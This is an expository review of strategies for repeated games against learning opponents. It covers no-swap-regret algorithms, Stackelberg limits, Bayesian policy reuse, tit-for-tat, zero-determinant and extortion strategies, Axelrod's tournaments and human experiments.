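The standard construction runs one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy outputs a probability distribution over the actions. The player chooses a distribution that equals the weighted average of these outputs, where each copy's weight is the probability that the player plays that copy's action. For example, with two actions, if the first copy gives the first action probability 0.9 and the second copy gives it 0.3, the player plays it with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

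Deng and colleagues prove that such a rule holds the opponent to its Stackelberg value in the long run. Their proof groups the rounds by the player's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds, since otherwise replacing it would have earned the player noticeably more. The opponent therefore does no better in any group than it could by committing to one mixed strategy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Against any rule without it, the opponent can exceed its Stackelberg value in some game by an amount proportional to T.

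The theorem limits what the opponent can earn but does not promise the player a good result, since the Stackelberg outcome may itself be poor for the player. The limit can also take a very long time to apply, as in this game from the same review, again with the opponent's payoff first:

| | Player plays left | Player plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Opponent plays down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

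The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because the player prefers right whenever the opponent might play up. But choosing left lowers the player's payoff by at most 0.01 per round, so if the player's average swap regret is r, the opponent can earn up to r/0.01 per round. For an algorithm set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, the best bound on average swap regret in the review is 0.07 after 1,000 rounds, which does not limit the opponent's earnings. The bound guarantees that the opponent earns less than 0.1 per round only after about 5.5 million rounds, though the player loses little in the meantime.

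### Choosing an algorithm when the opponent's payoffs follow a known distribution

No-swap-regret rules don't use what a player knows about its opponent's interests. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a player that knows its own payoffs and has a list of k possible payoff functions for the opponent, each with a known probability. The player commits to a learning algorithm and reveals it. The opponent then plays the sequence of moves that earns it the most against that algorithm.

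Their method replaces the search over algorithms with a search over outcomes, where an outcome is the long-run frequency of each pair of actions. The player assigns one outcome to each type of opponent and maximises its own expected payoff under three conditions:

- Every assigned outcome leaves the player with no regret.
- Each type prefers its own outcome to those assigned to the other types.
- Each type earns at least its Stackelberg value.

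The third condition is necessary because an opponent can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret algorithm. A linear program finds the best assignment in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of types. The resulting algorithm lets the opponent bring about any of the assigned outcomes and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent deviates.

This can earn more than a no-swap-regret rule, even with only one possible type. The following game shows how (opponent's payoff first).

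| | Player plays left | Player plays middle | Player plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 0, 1 | 2, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.2 |

Against a no-swap-regret rule, the opponent does best by always playing down, which earns it 1 and the player 0.2. Suppose the player instead offers to alternate between middle and right, as long as the opponent alternates between up and down in step. The opponent then averages 1.5 and the player 0.5. The player has no regret, because always playing left would also have earned 0.5. It does have swap regret, because left would have been better than middle whenever the opponent played up. By accepting this small swap regret, the player gives the opponent a reason to alternate, which is better for both than the opponent always playing down.

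If the opponent's payoffs are not on the list, the player loses its guarantee on expected payoff but keeps its no-regret guarantee. Keeping the no-regret guarantee can mean a much lower payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it limits the player to about 1 per round, whereas a player that commits to tit-for-tat earns about 3 against an opponent that knows of the commitment and plans ahead.

Without the no-regret requirement, finding the best algorithm is harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method that comes within ε of the best payoff in time

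(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k))

where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. This is practical only if the game or the list of types is small. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any algorithm can hold each type to a given maximum payoff. The problem is easier if the player wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type on the list. An efficient algorithm starts with an optimistic target and restarts with a more cautious one whenever the target proves unreachable.

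All these results assume that the opponent knows the algorithm, plans over the whole game and sees the player's exact probabilities in each round. A naive learner does not plan this way and might never find the outcome the player intended for it.

### Libraries of opponent types

A player can also prepare for particular strategies instead of particular payoffs. In Bayesian Policy Reuse, the player keeps a library of opponent strategies, a set of its own policies, and a record of how well each policy does against each strategy. After every episode, it uses Bayes' rule and its reward to update its belief about which strategy it faces, then picks a promising policy. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) extends this to opponents that use the same kind of reasoning. Its agent, Bayes-ToMoP, also models what the opponent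 believes about the agent's policy.

Theory supports using types when each type's response is stable. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) considers an opponent that sees the player's action before responding. The player learns the opponent's type after each round. The player does not know how any type responds, but assumes that similar actions and similar types lead to similar responses.

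Their algorithm, StackelUCB, estimates a range for each response and credits each of the player's actions with the best reward that any response in that range would give. It then uses multiplicative weights on these optimistic rewards, and its average regret tends to zero. They state that this regret guarantee is impossible in general if responses can be arbitrary. Their setting also avoids the first-move problem, because each type's response depends only on the current action.

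A library of opponent strategies is less useful when the opponent's strategy is not in it. Bayes-ToMoP checks for this using its win rate over the last h episodes. If this rate falls below a threshold, the agent concludes that the opponent is using a new strategy. For example, suppose the agent normally wins 80% of episodes and the threshold is 60%. If a new strategy lowers the agent's chance of winning to 50%, the agent detects the change once its win rate over the last h episodes falls below 60%.

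| Episodes checked, h | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 62% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 90% |

An agent's lifetime in Lee and colleagues' matrix-game tournaments is fifty episodes. After detecting a new strategy, the agent must still learn a response to it. Yang and colleagues assume that the opponent keeps the same strategy while the agent learns, and warn that learning may not converge otherwise. This assumption does not hold when the opponent is also learning.

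Adding learning opponents to the library in advance is also difficult. As Loftin and Oliehoek explain, a player's prior has to allow for the opponent's actual beliefs about the player, and those beliefs depend on the player's prior.

Some failures would not trigger the alarm. Suppose a player whose library contains constant defection meets the contrary opponent and cooperates in round one. From then on the player sees only defection, defects in response and earns 1 per round, exactly as its records predict. It cannot tell from these results that a different first move would have earned 5.

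## Tit-for-tat and zero-determinant strategies: influence without a model of learning

A player can influence a learning opponent without adapting to it. The player uses a fixed strategy to which cooperation is the best reply, and leaves the opponent to find that reply. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, attributes the resulting cooperation to the opponent's learning, which makes achieving cooperation a problem of controlling other agents. The player doesn't need to estimate the opponent's weights, step size or learning rule.

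### What tit-for-tat needs

Tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy of this kind. Suppose a lone defector earns 5 points and a lone cooperator 0, while each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent then averages 3 points per round by always cooperating, 2.5 by alternating and about 1 by always defecting. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points when it defects and loses 3 in the next round. The threat of retaliation therefore doesn't deter an opponent that gives the next round less than two-thirds the weight of the current one.

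To play tit-for-tat, an agent has to see the opponent's last action and tell whether it was cooperative. It needs no payoffs, simulator or practice, and no memory beyond one round. But someone must first have labelled the actions as cooperation or defection. An agent can recognise the opponent's cooperation from its own payoffs, since it earns more whenever the opponent cooperates, though it cannot tell from them which of its own two actions helps the opponent.

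The opponent must also account for how its moves affect later rounds, which naive learners do but no-regret learners that choose one move at a time do not.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In the first, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random played 200 rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match, according to the score table in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Mutual cooperation in every round would have given each player 600 points, and mutual defection 200. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Axelrod published his analysis and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63.

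Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply. It won the first tournament on total points, by doing fairly well with many partners. Rapoport and colleagues show how much this win depended on the tournament's format. They divided its programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. Tit-for-tat came last when the programs were ranked by matches won, because it won none.

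Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit-for-tat because programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and many entrants had written theirs knowing that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

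These contests were between fixed programs, which could react to a partner during a match but did not retrain between matches. They are good evidence that tit-for-tat does well with many kinds of partner, but only indirect evidence that it can change what a learner learns.

### How one player can tie the two scores together

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes a much larger family of strategies that includes tit-for-tat. A player using one of these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies remembers only the last round, yet fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

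A short counting argument shows why. Let X be the player. Each round has four possible outcomes: (1) both cooperate, (2) only X cooperates, (3) only X defects, and (4) both defect. Let vᵢ be the long-run share of rounds with outcome i, and pᵢ the probability that X cooperates in the round after outcome i.

X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Each of X's moves also follows from the outcome before it, so the same share equals p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

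(p₁ − 1)·v₁ + (p₂ − 1)·v₂ + p₃·v₃ + p₄·v₄ = 0

The opponent's strategy affects the shares, but the equation holds for any strategy. X now chooses the four probabilities so that the number multiplying each share equals

α · (X's payoff in that outcome) + β · (opponent's payoff in that outcome) + γ

Averaged over all rounds, the payoffs become the long-run scores s₁ for X and s₂ for the opponent, so

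α·s₁ + β·s₂ + γ = 0

Press and Dyson reach this result by setting a determinant to zero, which gave the strategies their name. They also prove that the opponent cannot escape the relation by remembering more rounds or by changing its strategy on every move.

For tit-for-tat, the four multipliers are 0, −1, 1 and 0. These are one-fifth of the difference between the players' payoffs, so tit-for-tat enforces s₁ = s₂. If X instead cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, the opponent averages exactly 2 whatever it does. With other probabilities, X can fix the opponent's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, but it cannot fix its own. Press and Dyson suggest that X could slowly vary the score it allows, rewarding any habit it finds in the opponent's last 1,000 moves.

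### Extortion by a factor of three

An extortionate strategy claims a multiple of the opponent's gains above the mutual-defection payoff. With a factor of 3, the relation is

s₁ − 1 = 3 · (s₂ − 1)

The multipliers must then be proportional to (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (the opponent's payoff − 1). X can scale this expression by any positive number up to 1/13 without making any probability negative. The table uses 1/26.

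| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Opponent's payoff − 1 | First − 3 × second | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| X alone cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| X alone defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. X then earns an average of 41/11 per round, or about 3.73, and the opponent earns 21/11, or about 1.91. The next table compares these payoffs with those against opponents that cooperate less.

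| Opponent cooperates | X's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In half of rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

X never falls behind in the long run, but it profits only if the opponent cooperates. Extortion therefore depends on an opponent that adapts to raise its own score and accepts that X gains three times as much. A larger extortion factor also weakens the opponent's incentive to cooperate. With a factor of 10, full cooperation by the opponent would earn X 4.13 but the opponent only 1.31, barely more than it gets by always defecting.

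The calculation also uses the opponent's payoffs, which are in the third column of the first table. If X assumes mutual defection is worth 1 to the opponent when it is actually worth 2, the strategy fails. Full cooperation still gives the opponent 1.91, so it does better by always defecting, which leaves X with 1. Tit-for-tat equalises scores in any symmetric two-action game without using the payoffs, but an extortioner has to know them.

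The relation also takes time to hold. By the counting argument, the expected gap between s₁ − 1 and 3(s₂ − 1) after T rounds is at most 26/T. The bound is a negligible 0.026 points over 1,000 rounds, but 1.3 points in a 20-round episode.

### Will a learner find the cooperative reply?

An opponent that improves by small steps could get stuck before it reaches cooperation, even if cooperation is its best reply. Press and Dyson simulated learners climbing their own payoff gradient against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. All of them reached the highest score available to them, which also gave the extortioner its maximum.

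Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved that this holds for every ZD strategy that makes the two scores rise together, whether extortionate, fair or generous. The proof requires that the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator add up to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. Here the sum is 5, and the limits are 2 and 6. Under that condition, provided the opponent does not stop where a small change would still help, every path along which its score keeps rising leads to the best scores for both players, so X does not need to know which path the opponent will take.

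Outside that range the guarantee fails. In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Mirani and McAvoy (2021) changed the payoffs to 5, 4, 3 and 0, so that mutual defection was nearly as good as mutual cooperation. They tested 100 ZD strategies, each against gradient learners with 100 different starting points. Against every strategy, some learners got stuck in mutual defection, about 15% on average.

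Strategies outside the ZD family can fail even with the usual payoffs. In one example from the same paper, the learner could have earned 2.57 by cooperating, but from 61% of starting points it settled on constant defection and earned 1.06. A player that designs its own reciprocal strategy therefore has to check both that cooperating earns the learner more and that the learner will end up cooperating from different starting points.

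All these results assume that the opponent knows the exact gradient of its long-run payoff, which a real opponent has to estimate from play while X waits.

### People who would rather punish

Press and Dyson expected extortion to work less well on an opponent that believes the extortioner might change strategy. Such an opponent can treat the demand as an ultimatum and refuse it, accepting a loss in the hope of better terms, although refusing is futile if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

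People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against one of four computer strategies, without telling them what their opponent was. Two strategies were extortionate, the harsher with a factor of 3. The other two were "generous" ZD strategies, which accept the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. The stronger generous strategy enforced the relation 3 − s₁ = 3 · (3 − s₂).

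The extortioners outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous strategies did. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. The extortion factor made punishment cheap for the victim, since a person who cooperated 10% less with the harsher extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round, while the extortioner lost 2.9 cents.

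*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) later found the reverse ranking in one condition. It compared the harsher extortioner with the stronger generous strategy, varying whether people knew they were playing a computer and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds. Extortion earned more only when people knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round against 2.26 for generosity. People's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

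People thus behaved like the learners in the theory when they had time to learn and no human opponent to resent. Even then, the extortioner's average score was slightly below the 3 points that mutual cooperation gives and well below the theoretical 3.73. It rose above 3 only late in the game, reaching 3.13 over the last 60 rounds.

People also try extortion themselves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, the attempts ended cooperation.

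### When neither player gives way

When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each tries to enforce a surplus three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both score 1. An extortioner gets the same result against tit-for-tat, which enforces equal scores. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) concludes that ZD strategies are not stable in an evolving population unless their users can recognise each other and behave differently when they meet.

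A fixed strategy can also shape an extortioner that adjusts its demands. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which a higher extortion factor lowers the extortioner's own payoff. An extortioner that seeks the highest payoff therefore does best by offering an equal split.

Which player shapes the other can therefore depend on which is slower to change. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) study a related advantage in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*. Their players occasionally compare their current action with the alternative and may switch. A sensitive player nearly always picks the better action, while an insensitive one often switches at random. The noise is in the learning, and players see each other's moves correctly.

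In their snowdrift example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator 0.1, so each player wants to be the lone defector. When an insensitive player is the lone cooperator, it switches to defection at 45% of its opportunities, even though this lowers its payoff by 0.1. A much more sensitive player would switch at only 17%. Once both are defecting, the sensitive player soon starts cooperating, which makes the insensitive player the lone defector. Switching would now lower the insensitive player's payoff by 0.5, so it leaves this role less often than it left the other and earns more overall.

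In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an erratic learner usually earns less than a more sensitive one, which defects more. When Couto and colleagues also let sensitivity evolve, it kept rising in most prisoner's dilemmas, and average payoffs fell as defection spread. When players chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection in a repeated game, the outcome depended on how much they valued the future. Sensitivity could rise without limit, settle at a moderate level, or split the population into two types.

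### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages 2.25 instead of 3. This happens however rare the mistakes are, though rarer mistakes take longer to lower the average. With a 1% chance of error per move, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

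When Knight and colleagues added errors at this rate to Axelrod's second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They note that the test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

Generous tit-for-tat recovers from errors by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If two players each forgive one defection in three, they average 2.97 at the same 1% error rate, close to the 3 they would get without errors. But forgiveness also makes defection more profitable. Against a player that forgives one time in three, an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, as much as it would get by always cooperating. Any more forgiveness would make alternating the better reply. This limit depends on the opponent's payoffs, so generous tit-for-tat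 needs information that plain tit-for-tat doesn't.

Generous strategies can score well even without errors. Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament of ZD strategies to Axelrod's field. A generous ZD strategy came first with 2.83 points per round, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.81. The other ZD strategies were scattered through the ranking.

Errors affect extortion differently. If the extortioner with factor 3 misreads one opponent move in ten, it sometimes rewards defection and punishes cooperation. A constant defector then earns 1.22 and a constant cooperator 1.69, so the gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting falls by about half, from 0.91 to 0.47. The extortioner can now also earn less than its opponent, getting only 0.95 against the constant defector.

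### Games without a cooperate button

The labels "cooperate" and "defect" can mislead even in a two-action game. Mirani and McAvoy include a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0, but a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Two players who take turns defecting average 3 each, more than two who always cooperate. Against a ZD strategy that equalises the scores, about 84% of learners found the best available reply, which involved a lot of alternation and scored 2.79. The others scored less, and some ended up cooperating every round for 2 points.

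In the Coin Game, cooperation takes many moves, so an agent can't reciprocate just by copying its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version of tit-for-tat that switches between whole policies. They trained one policy to maximise both players' total reward and another to be selfish. Their agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains by departing from it. When the gain becomes large enough, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel it, then returns to cooperation. To estimate those gains, the agent needs the partner's rewards and a way to predict how play would have continued. Ordinary tit-for-tat needs neither when each action is already labelled as cooperation or defection.
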